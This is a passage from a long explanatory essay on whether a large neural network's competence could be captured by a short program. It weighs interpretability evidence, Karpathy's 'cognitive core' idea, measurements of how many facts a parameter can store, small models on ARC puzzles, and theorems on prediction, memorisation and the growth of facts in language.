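They acknowledge that a zip file is also a compressed description, yet gives no more understanding than the original. They also allow that models may memorise some answers and in some cases may have only "bags of faulty heuristics". The definition compares two lengths, and both can be large. Ergo's base model predicts unseen code very well, so by this definition code is full of structure, but the model needs over a trillion parameters to exploit it.

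Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that only reproduce a network's outputs from those that also follow its steps. The one-line rule for addition modulo 113 gives the same answers as the small network that researchers decoded, but the network computes them using trigonometry. The rule could therefore replace the network, but it doesn't describe how the network works. A replacement only has to match the outputs, so a short program might exist even if the network contains nothing like it.

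### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Most of what researchers see in a large network looks like a mess, but defenders of the hypothesis argue that this doesn't show the network lacks a compact program. They cite an experiment on a chip that is known to run programs. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors and could record the state of every one while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, although each game fits on a cartridge of about four kilobytes.

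An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, though the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 of them made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games and not for others because they carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, that only some games need when they start. A neuroscientist might have mistaken one of these for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording's methods found real patterns in the data but never got near the description that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, does some arithmetic on its registers and stores the result.

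People who think networks contain programs conclude that single neurons may be the wrong place to look, as single transistors were. They think a neuron that responds to both cats and cars may be a normal sign of a program that the network has encoded in some other way. This considerably weakens the argument from messiness, since the available tools would probably miss a program even if the network contained one.

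But the experiment gives no reason to think that a program is there, since the same methods would have failed on a chip with random wiring. Engineers also designed the Atari chip in separate modules so that they could understand and test it. Nothing in training rewards a network for being understandable. Systems shaped by selection, such as living cells, tend to have recognisable modules with many untidy connections between them, and networks may be more like cells than chips.

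Defenders of the hypothesis concede that clean, complete and clearly correct accounts of what a network does are very rare, and that on this evidence alone the known cases could be strange exceptions. When researchers apply current tools to real language models, they usually explain only a small part of the network, and less convincingly than Olah and colleagues explained InceptionV1. The defenders think other networks contain programs too, and that the clean cases are exceptional because they are easy to read. A convolutional network like InceptionV1 has few connections per neuron, and the network that learned modular addition was shallow and trained under a strong penalty on large weights. The defenders suggest that these constraints pushed each program into a form that people could recognise.

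They also have no precise definition of which program a given network contains. A program is made of distinct steps, but weights vary smoothly, so one can move gradually from a network that has a certain subroutine to one that lacks it, with no obvious point where the subroutine disappears. One clue is that some weights make no difference. A neuron that never activates could be deleted without changing the network's behaviour, so the size of the program may be much smaller than the number of weights. The hypothesis doesn't predict how much smaller.

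### Composed, but not necessarily short

Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not be possible to replace a large network with a short program. In InceptionV1, one grid of weights and a rule for rotating it can describe a whole family of curve detectors, because a curve has the same shape at every angle. But the network also has to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog in ImageNet. A program for this could share its detectors for ears, fur and snouts among all the breeds, but it would still have to record what distinguishes each one, and there is no reason to think that the facts about beagles follow from the facts about poodles. The program would be composed of reusable parts, as the hypothesis says, but it would get longer with every breed.

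The length of the program therefore depends more on how much a network reuses its parts than on whether it has parts. The circuits studied so far don't show how much reuse is typical, because researchers report the circuits they can explain, and these are likely to be the ones with the most symmetry and reuse. Nobody has worked out how much of InceptionV1's accuracy depends on such circuits and how much on the many small weights around them.

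A program can fit the hypothesis's definition and still be hard to read. Machine code is an example, because a compiler discards the source code's names and comments and leaves a long list of simple steps that hardly anyone can read. A network's program might be even harder to read, since nobody wrote source code for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the possibility that a model relies on "alien concepts", which can't be translated into terms that people understand. They propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose weaker form is that most of the important behaviour of such a system is understandable to humans. They think that interpretability research depends on this conjecture, but they offer no argument that it is true.

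## The view that skill is small and factual knowledge is large

The dog breed example suggests that both positions could be partly right. A network may need a separate entry for each breed but only one procedure for using the entries. On this view, most of a large model's weights store facts, and the skill of reasoning takes up a small part that is separable in principle. That part might then have a short form even though the facts would not.

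### A core and a store

The view's best-known advocate is Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that learning to predict internet text does two unrelated things: it fills a model with knowledge, and it builds the circuits that let the model spot patterns and solve problems. Karpathy wants to keep the circuits and remove most of the knowledge. He calls what would remain a "cognitive core" and guesses that a good one would need about a billion parameters, compared with around a trillion in the best models of the time. It would have to look up most facts but would recognise when it needed to. In a post from the same year, quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he allowed for "a few billion".

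Karpathy thinks current models are so large because their training text is mostly garbage, such as stock tickers. Compressing it all takes a very large model, and he thinks most of that compression is "memory work instead of cognitive work". Even so, models retain little of the text. Patel calculated that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token, and Karpathy calls what remains a "hazy recollection". He also thinks that memory interferes with reasoning. A language model can recite a random string after one or two training passes, which no person could do, and he believes that people's poor memory forces them to learn general patterns.

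Other people in the field expect something similar. According to Windows Central, Sam Altman's ideal system is "a very tiny model" with superhuman reasoning, room for a trillion tokens of input and access to every tool. François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, may go further. According to Summify's machine-made summary of an interview, he predicts that artificial general intelligence might fit in under 10,000 lines of code operating on a knowledge base. If the summary is right, he expects a program short enough for a person to read.

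At 40 characters a line, 10,000 lines of code take up 400 kilobytes, while a billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 gigabytes, 5,000 times as much. Patel asked why millions of parameters wouldn't be enough for the core. He said gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, was already much better than the original GPT-4, which he estimated had over a trillion. Karpathy replied that the core should need at least a billion "to do something interesting", but he had no calculation to support that number.

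### How many facts a parameter can hold

The other half of the view, that facts take up a lot of room, is easier to measure. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random. One person's details therefore gave no clue to anyone else's, and the full set was as incompressible as the random exceptions in the corrupted addition table. There are about 2.1 × 10^14 possible combinations, so each biography contains 47.6 bits, or about six bytes.

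Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of people described in the training data from 10,000 to 10 million and the size of the model from 1 million to 500 million parameters. Training presented each fact 1,000 times, usually in different wording. They used each model's errors to calculate the least information it must have stored. The best models held 2 bits per parameter and none held more than 2.3, whatever the number or width of their layers. With a little further training, the models could answer questions such as when a person was born, so they had not just memorised sentences.

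Storage capacity halved, to 1 bit per parameter, when each fact appeared only 100 times in the training data. When there were seven junk tokens for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Adding a label at the start of each useful passage reduced that loss to a factor of two.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no meaning and contain a known amount of information. A model's predictions can be used to compress text, so they measured how many bits each model saved when compressing the strings. As they added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a weights file hold nothing that the model can recall.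 With real text, they found that models memorise until they reach capacity and then start to learn general patterns, which fits Karpathy's idea that a limited memory helps.

The measured rate varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from the same kind of experiment. Its networks were much smaller (the smallest stored about 4,900 bits), and the paper presents its figures as amounts achieved, not as upper limits.

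Suppose a model has to store biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's for one billion people. That is 47.6 billion bits, which as a plain table, leaving out the names, would take up 6 gigabytes. The number of parameters needed depends on the rate, and Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, gives a sense of scale:

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a billion biographies | Share of Ergo's parameters |
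|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 13 billion | 1.2% |
| Each fact seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 24 billion | 2.2% |
| Each fact seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 48 billion | 4.3% |
| Random strings, very small networks (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 60 billion | 5.4% |
| Each fact seen 100 times, amid unlabelled junk (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.05 | 950 billion | 87% |

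A billion biographies would take up very little of Ergo's capacity if the training data were clean, but would nearly fill it if the data contained junk. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion well-trained parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less favourable estimate, that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. So facts may well account for most of a large model's size, but that could be because training stores them wastefully. These experiments measure how much a model can hold, but they don't show how much of any real model facts occupy.

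Weights are a poor format for facts. If each 16-bit weight stores 2 bits of knowledge, a network needs 48 gigabytes to hold the billion biographies, eight times the size of the table. The table is also exact, and anyone can look up a row and correct it. Real knowledge rarely comes in such neat rows. To the extent that it does, it can be translated into a readable form that is long but much shorter than the weights.

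### Words and grammar in a person's head

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, found a similar imbalance in people. They estimated how many bits it takes to distinguish what an English-speaking adult knows from the alternatives a learner might have had to learn. Of the 12.5 million bits in total, word meanings took 12 million and grammar took 697. The sounds of words took 400,000 bits, their frequencies 80,000 and the basic units of speech 750. The estimate for word meanings assumes that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, that meanings vary along about 300 dimensions, and that knowing a word settles roughly one bit on each dimension.

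The grammar figure comes from 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English. The words of a three-word sentence can be grouped into a tree in two ways, so identifying the right one takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible trees, so it takes about 14 bits. The total for all 111 sentences is 697 bits, if they share almost no structure. Mollica and Piantadosi's upper bound, which assumes that linguists could find twice as many independent sentences, is still only 1,394 bits.

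But 697 bits are enough only to record the right tree for each of those sentences. A program that could analyse new sentences would also need a method, whose length the estimate doesn't include. The figure for meanings is rough too. Mollica and Piantadosi give a range of about 0.8 million to 41 million bits for the total and leave out much of what speakers know, such as how to interpret a hint. Their 300 bits per word are also far below the megabytes per category that Lillicrap and Kording think possible, because knowing which objects count as accordions takes less information than knowing about accordions. Counting that further knowledge would make the imbalance larger. The estimate is good evidence that the vocabulary of a language is much larger than its rules, but it doesn't measure how much information reasoning takes.

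### Smaller models with the same scores

If reasoning takes few parameters, small models should be able to catch up with large ones on tests that don't depend on rare facts. In many cases they have. GPT-3, which probably has 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language, mathematics and general knowledge. A Gemma model 58 times smaller now scores about 65%, as the software engineer Sean Goedecke notes in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*

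*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) quantifies this trend. If a model with 3 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion would, its "capability density" is 2. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a figure that *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) repeats. At that rate, the performance of a trillion-parameter model would fit into a billion parameters in under three years and into a million in five and a half. The trend must stop at some point, but nobody knows where the limit is.

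Test scores can also rise because models train on material that resembles the tests. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's ability in absolute terms, and that the paper relies on widely used benchmarks. Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who give only their first names, call the paper "very suspect" without explaining why.

Bojie Li tested whether facts follow the same trend. He wrote or collected 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the year in which National Pingtung University of Education was founded (1940). He divided them into seven levels of obscurity, according to which of six reference models could answer them. Across open models, each tenfold increase in parameters raised scores by about 16 percentage points. He then compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to see whether newer models knew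 more than older ones of the same size. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, as estimated in 2025, scores should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of Li's study and found that more than 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that an undocumented scoring choice inflated his estimates of undisclosed model sizes. Correcting both problems cut his figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. But the flat trend held in every variation Benjamin and Lawrence tried. They disagree with Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because the law was never about the recall of facts. On their reading, models of a given size have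 become much better at procedural tests but no better at rare facts, as one would expect if skill can be compressed and facts can't.

Li's data are compatible with skill having taken up half of a typical model's parameters in 2023, or almost none of them. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, for procedures and for language, and argues that better training shrinks the last two and frees room for facts. If skill had shrunk from half of the parameters in 2023 to almost nothing by 2026, the room for facts would have doubled, and by Li's formula scores would have risen by about 4.5 points. The observed rise of 0.13 points a month adds up to about 4.2. The data do rule out the 600-fold improvement that the densing law would imply.

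Li's other results fit somewhat better with the idea that skill and factual knowledge are separate parts of a model. He compared 30 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Thinking raised the average factual score by only 2.3 points, and 12 of the models did no better with it. Among models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted factual scores better than the number used per token. This is consistent with a model storing many facts and using each only when it is relevant. Neither result shows whether a model could lose its facts and still reason as well.

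### Very small networks on abstract puzzles

The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need almost no factual knowledge, so they are a useful test of how small the skill can be. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), has 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of the test puzzles on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

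The model keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad, both as lists of numbers. A small network reads the puzzle, the draft and the scratchpad and updates the scratchpad several times, then uses the result to update the draft. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times, so later rounds can fix earlier mistakes. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) notes that a predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two separate networks with 27 million parameters in all and scored 40.3%. Using a single network for both updates made the model smaller and better. Because it repeats a few steps where a large network can do many different ones, it is shorter but takes longer to run.

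*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a system with only 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle. For each puzzle, it starts with new weights and adjusts them to find the shortest description of the grids in a puzzle whose answer is missing. The completed description supplies the answer. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. Since the weights don't carry over between puzzles, the lasting program is the code that adjusts them, an example of the compact learning rules that defenders of long descriptions already accept.

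Large models now do far better. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. According to Summify's summary, Chollet says that newer systems have saturated ARC-AGI-2 as well. The large models can also do many other things, whereas the Tiny Recursive Model solves only the type of puzzle it was trained on. Its 45% score shows that a surprising amount of this skill fits into 14 megabytes (at 16 bits per parameter). The remaining puzzles might need only better training, or they might need a larger network or more computation per puzzle. If they need a larger network, skill takes up space even when there are almost no facts to store.

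### Whether skill and facts come apart

Goedecke objects to the cognitive core mainly because reasoning may depend on background knowledge. People learn techniques from concrete examples and only later apply them more widely. If a network's technique depends on its examples in the same way, removing the examples would remove the technique. He also cites Anthropic research suggesting that larger models have more abstract concepts. Where a small model has a pattern of activity only for dogs, a large one also has patterns for animals and pets, and good reasoning may need these. He expects nobody will ever fully separate reasoning from the facts it works on.

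Karpathy accepts part of this. He thinks a core would need some basic education, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head. Even fast lookup also doesn't help a reasoner who doesn't know what to look for. A plumber who wonders why a pipe keeps leaking where copper meets steel can look up how the two metals react, but only if it occurs to her that they might. How much a reasoner needs to know to ask the right questions is unsettled, and it may be a great deal.

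Some knowledge is also neither a fact nor a general method. Strong Go players recognise thousands of shapes and know how to respond to each, and programmers have a similar number of small habits. If the rules for playing Go well have as long a tail as Lillicrap and Kording believe, a core that played well would have to contain much of that tail. It couldn't look the rules up in an encyclopaedia, because nobody has written them down. For such skills, the middle view amounts to the view that competence has no short form. Theorists have proved, under certain assumptions about the data, that a learner must memorise rare cases to predict well.

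Small models also owe part of their success to larger ones. Karpathy says that almost every small model is "almost certainly distilled" from a larger one. Goedecke explains that this works so well because a small model gets much more information from each sentence when it learns from a large model's probabilities. Ordinary training on the sentence "one plus one is five" penalises a model equally for ending it with "5" and with "sausage", whereas a large model gives "5" a fairly high probability and "sausage" almost none.

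Distillation is compatible with the existence of a short description, since a small model is just as small however someone found its weights. But it suggests that people may have to build the large network before they can get the small one. The small model may also have learned its teacher's answers to the kinds of questions that tests ask without learning to handle new ones, and the usual test scores would not reveal this.

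Even a perfect core would still be a neural network. A billion parameters at 16 bits each would fill around 670,000 pages. If networks store skill at the same 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts, that core holds at most 250 megabytes of information, or about 83,000 pages. Separating the core from the facts would leave much less to decode and let people check the facts, but they would still have to decode the core.

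### An experiment that would separate them

One could train a series of models on the same data, with sizes from 100 million to 100 billion parameters, and give them all problems from an invented subject, such as the tax law of a fictional country. A short handbook would contain every fact they needed, so memorised knowledge wouldn't help. They would also take a closed-book test like Li's. If the core is small, scores with the handbook should level off early, at around a billion parameters if Karpathy is right, while scores on rare facts keep climbing. If scores with the handbook also keep climbing, reasoning needs more parameters too.

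Each of the smaller models would have to be trained twice, once with a large teacher and once without. If only the models trained with a teacher reached the plateau, a small core exists but ordinary training doesn't find it. The problems would also have to be hard enough that the largest models don't get nearly everything right, or the scores would level off because there was little room left to improve.

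A more direct method is to remove the memorised material from an existing model and test whether it can still reason. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, describes an attempt to do this. The method uses the shape of the loss around the trained weights (how sharply the error changes as the weights move) to separate memorisation from reasoning. A small set of passages that the model is known to have memorised is used to decide where and how heavily to edit. If a model edited in this way failed Li's questions but still solved the handbook problems, that would be strong evidence for a separate core. If it failed both, the result would be harder to interpret, because a clumsy edit could damage a core that a better one would have left intact.

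## What the theorems about description length show

Measurements of existing networks can't show how short a program for the same task could be, because the shortest program may be one that nobody has tried. A theorem can cover every possible program. But the theorems in this area assume idealised learners and data, so what they imply about real networks depends on how well those assumptions fit.

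### A learner for every sequence

Solomonoff's method of averaging over all programs can learn to predict any sequence that a computer could generate, but no computer can carry it out. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that any very general predictor that a computer can run must be a long program.

In his set-up, a sequence is an endless string of 0s and 1s that some program can generate, and its complexity is the length of the shortest such program. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one. It has learned a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Predictors may use unlimited time and data. The theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must be at least n bits long, minus a constant that does not depend on n.

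The proof uses the predictor to build a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. For any predictor, a second program can run it on the digits so far and output the opposite of its guess. Suppose the predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The second program outputs 1, the predictor guesses 1, the program outputs 0, and so on. The sequence is 101010..., and the predictor gets every digit wrong. A cleverer predictor would learn this sequence, but the same construction gives another sequence that it gets wrong.

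Any program that predicts the next digit of a binary sequence can be turned into a second program, which runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instructions for flipping digits take 50, that sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. So any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,050 bits must be longer than 1,000 bits. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the second program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each digit and output the less likely one.

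Legg also designed a predictor that comes close to this limit. It runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and copies one whose output matches the digits so far. Besides a small amount of code, it stores only the number of these programs that produce digits forever, which takes about n bits.

A short predictor can still learn some extremely complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever, although a program that generates the sequence needs about a million bits. A more useful predictor looks for a repeating block and continues it. It can learn the endless repetition of any block, however long and random, because it copies each digit from earlier in the sequence and so doesn't need to contain the block itself.

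Ordinary training works in much the same way. Lillicrap and Kording's 100 lines of training code are about 32,000 bits at 40 characters a line. By Legg's theorem, there is a sequence of roughly that complexity that this code can't learn to predict. But the proof builds the sequence by running the code at every step and choosing the opposite of its prediction, and photographs and text aren't produced that way. The closest real case may be an opponent in a game who has a copy of the program and checks its reply before each move.

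The theorem also doesn't limit the size of trained weights. Legg's predictors can reread all the past data before each guess, whereas a network in use has only its weights and a limited stretch of recent input. Anything it keeps from earlier data has to be stored in the weights, which the theorem doesn't count.

The sequences that only a long predictor can learn are also very slow to generate. Legg describes a small predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit some program can reach in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, picks the first one in a fixed order that reproduces those digits, and copies its next digit. It can learn any sequence that a real computer could generate at a reasonable speed, but after 100 digits it would need up to 2^202 steps, or about 6 × 10^60, to guess the next one.

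This small predictor is useless under a time limit. Legg points out that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, because flipping a digit takes almost no time, so the sequence that defeats a fast predictor can be generated nearly as fast as the predictor runs. A fast predictor that learns every sequence a fast program of up to n bits can generate must therefore be about n bits long. Legg thought the best way forward might be to restrict both the sequences and the predictors and ask how quickly a predictor learns, but he expected this to be a much harder problem.

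He also proved that above a certain complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find it and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which the theorem rules out. People might still be able to read such a predictor and explain its individual guesses, but they couldn't prove that it learns all those sequences.

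### Data that a short program generated

Legg's theorem is about the worst case. In a favourable case, a short program generated the labels in the training data. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) proves that, of the networks that fit such data, the one with the shortest description will very probably be right about new inputs too.

Any program in a simple language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, if-statements and loops can be turned into a neural network. Each variable gets a neuron, and most statements become one or two layers. To test whether x is zero, for example, the network computes r(x + 1) + r(x − 1) − 2r(x), where r replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if x is 0, and 6 + 4 − 10 = 0 if x is 5. A loop becomes the same block of layers repeated many times. The network's description can include the block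 once, along with the number of repetitions, so a short program always gives a network with a fairly short description.

The rest of the proof relies on there being only about 10^301 descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer. A network that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs has at most a 99% chance of being right about any one random example, so its chance of being right about all 70,500 is at most about 10^−308. The chance that any network this inaccurate, with a description of 1,000 bits or fewer, fits all the examples is therefore less than one in a million. If the true program corresponds to a network of at most 1,000 bits, the shortest network that fits the data is no longer than that, so it almost certainly errs on less than 1% of inputs.

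The main example in Chatterjee and Sudijono's paper is recognising prime numbers. An 11-line program with nine variables multiplies pairs of numbers and checks whether any product equals the input. They show that, among networks that fit n randomly chosen numbers up to N, each labelled as prime or not, the one with the shortest description has an average error of at most a constant times ln N divided by n.

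That constant is large because the bound grows with the cube of the program's length and the square of its number of variables. Their product, about 108,000, is multiplied by the logarithm of the largest value in the program. If the proof's one unspecified factor were 1, guaranteeing an error of 1% on numbers up to a trillion would take about 600 million examples. That would be a real achievement, since the sample is only 0.06% of the numbers and always answering "not prime" would be wrong nearly 4% of the time. For numbers up to a million, the same formula gives about 300 million examples, far more than there are numbers.

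A network with a short description can also be enormous. The prime-testing program has three nested loops because it multiplies by repeated addition. For numbers up to 1,000, the conversion repeats each loop's layers about a million times, so the network has over 10^18 layers. The theorem's measure of length is therefore almost unaffected by running time.

Chatterjee and Sudijono offer no practical way to find the shortest network other than trying them all, and they prove nothing about gradient training. They convert programs into networks but not networks into programs, and they expect that the shortest network may sometimes differ greatly from the original program. For example, if no number in the sample were prime, the shortest network would answer "not prime" every time.

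The theorem also doesn't show that a network that predicts well must have a short description. For a network that fits a million labelled photographs perfectly, the counting argument guarantees an error rate under 25% on new photographs only if the network's description is shorter than about 52 kilobytes. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that the smallest practical ImageNet network takes up 400 kilobytes, so the argument can't explain why such networks work unless their descriptions can be made much shorter than their files.

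A version of the theorem covers data with some wrong labels. A network that fits all the labels must then include a list of exceptions, as the exact program for the corrupted addition table does. The list grows in proportion to the number of wrong labels, and the upper bound on error for new inputs rises roughly in proportion to the fraction of labels that are wrong. Chatterjee and Sudijono note that the description would grow much less if a short pseudo-random generator had produced the wrong labels.

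### Cases that appear only once

Many labels come neither from a short program nor from random errors. A large collection of bird photographs has many pictures of common species in ordinary poses and only a few pictures of each of many unusual cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, shows that even the best possible learner has to memorise individual cases in data like this.

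In Feldman's definition, a learner has memorised a photograph's label if it gets the label right after training on that photograph but probably wouldn't have without it. He models the data as a mixture of many subgroups, such as photographs of one species from one angle. The learner knows roughly how many subgroups are common and how many are rare, but not which ones. It can't work out a subgroup's label until it has seen an example from it.

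One of his theoretical examples uses a sample of 1,000 photographs with two possible labels. The photographs are drawn from 500 uncommon subgroups, each making up one photograph in a thousand, and 500,000 freak subgroups, each making up one in a million, so each type accounts for half of all photographs. In the sample, about 184 uncommon subgroups and about 500 freak ones will appear exactly once.

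Memorising the label of one of the 184 is useful because it will apply to one future photograph in a thousand, while memorising the label of one of the 500 is almost useless. But the learner has seen one photograph of each and can't tell the two types apart. If it memorises all 684 labels, its error on new photographs will be about 34%, the lowest possible, since many subgroups don't appear in the sample. If it memorises none, it has to guess on another 18% of new photographs and gets half of those wrong, so its error rises to about 43%.

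The extra error is at least the number of once-seen examples that the learner fails to fit, multiplied by the average frequency of subgroups that appear once. Feldman calculates the effect for a long-tailed distribution with subgroup frequencies in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

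This happens only if many subgroups have a frequency of about 1/n, where n is the sample size. Feldman also proves that if every subgroup is much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring the examples seen only once adds almost no error.

Experiments on standard image collections support the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found examples that networks had memorised, and removing these from the training data significantly lowered accuracy on new images. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the network much worse at classifying the test image. Results that Feldman cites on differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, also support the theory. Such training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs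 of house numbers. The images that privately trained networks get wrong are mostly unusual.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that studies of language support the theory, but adds that it isn't clear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical data.

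Feldman points out that compressing a model limits what it can memorise, so by the theorem it reduces accuracy, and the loss can fall disproportionately on the least common groups. A compressed model could therefore score nearly as well as the original on average but do much worse on rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott have the same worry about short summaries.

However, the theorem counts only labels, which take up little space. Seventeen per cent of 50,000 examples is 8,500 labels, and with ten classes these come to about 3.5 kilobytes. The network also has to recognise when a new photograph belongs to one of the rare subgroups. This may take far more space, but the theorem doesn't measure it.

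It also assumes that the learner can't predict the label of a rare subgroup from the rest of the data. Feldman gives two main reasons why this might be true. The true labelling may be so complex that the other examples give little information about it, or a simple rule may exist but be too hard to compute from the data. In the second case, a short program for the rare cases exists, and the learner has to memorise them only because it can't find that program.

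A model that memorises rare cases may still reuse parts in the way defenders of compact algorithms expect. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on this theory and suggests that models can combine memorised rare features to handle new examples. If so, a program that left out the rare cases would also lose the combinations built from them.

### Text that keeps revealing facts

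Another set of theorems concerns whether text ever runs out of new facts. Reading the first half of a long text makes the second half easier to predict, and the number of bits this saves is the mutual information between the halves. For text from a simple random process with a short memory, the saving soon stops growing as the text gets longer. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg conjectured that for human language it keeps growing as a power of the text's length.

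*There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (Dębowski, 2022) cites measurements in English, French, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Japanese that put the power at about 0.8. A text ten times as long would then have about 6.3 times as much mutual information between its halves. The conjecture also fits the way language models improve with more data. If the power is 0.8, the gap between a model's loss and the best possible loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.2, so halving the gap takes 32 times as much text.

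Dębowski explains the pattern with a model called the Santa Fe process. It starts with an infinite list of coin tosses, made once and then fixed, which represent facts. A text consists of statements such as "toss number 7 was heads" and never contradicts itself. The toss numbers follow a long-tailed distribution, so some tosses are mentioned very often and others hardly ever. With a suitable distribution, the number of facts a text reveals grows as its length to the power of 0.8, so a text a thousand times as long reveals about 250 times as many facts.

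If a text keeps revealing new independent facts, no finite program can predict it as well as possible forever, because the program would need the whole infinite list of facts. In *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, Dębowski (2017) calls a process perigraphic if the number of independent facts that a reader can infer from a text grows as a power of the text's length. If human language is perigraphic, the shortest near-perfect predictor gets longer without limit as the body of text grows.

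His main theorem is that the number of independent, lasting facts in a text can't grow faster than the number of distinct word-like strings in it. A data compressor can keep a table of how often each letter follows each string. A fact that appears in both halves of the text adds to the mutual information between them, which can't be much larger than this table. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), also by Dębowski, gives an earlier version of the connection between Hilberg's conjecture, vocabulary and facts.

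The theorem only sets an upper bound on the number of facts, so it can't show that language contains many of them. Dębowski found that the number of word-like strings in a sample of Shakespeare's plays grows roughly as a power of the sample's length, and he supposes that the number of facts does too. But he acknowledges that some systems of communication may have far fewer facts than words. He considers this counterintuitive for human language and says it would be extremely interesting if true.

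The assumptions are also open to question. The 2017 version requires the statistics of language to stay the same over time. The 2022 version relaxes this but still requires the text's information content per letter to settle to a steady rate. Both need facts that never change, although many facts in real text, such as who is prime minister, do change. The results concern texts of unlimited length, so a power law in existing collections might level off in larger ones.

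The hardest condition to check is that Dębowski's facts are random, meaning that no short program could produce their digits. As with the corrupted addition table, nobody could tell such digits from the output of a good pseudo-random generator. Measurements with data compressors therefore support the claim that practical predictors keep needing more storage, but they don't show that no short predictor exists.

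### Why running time has to count

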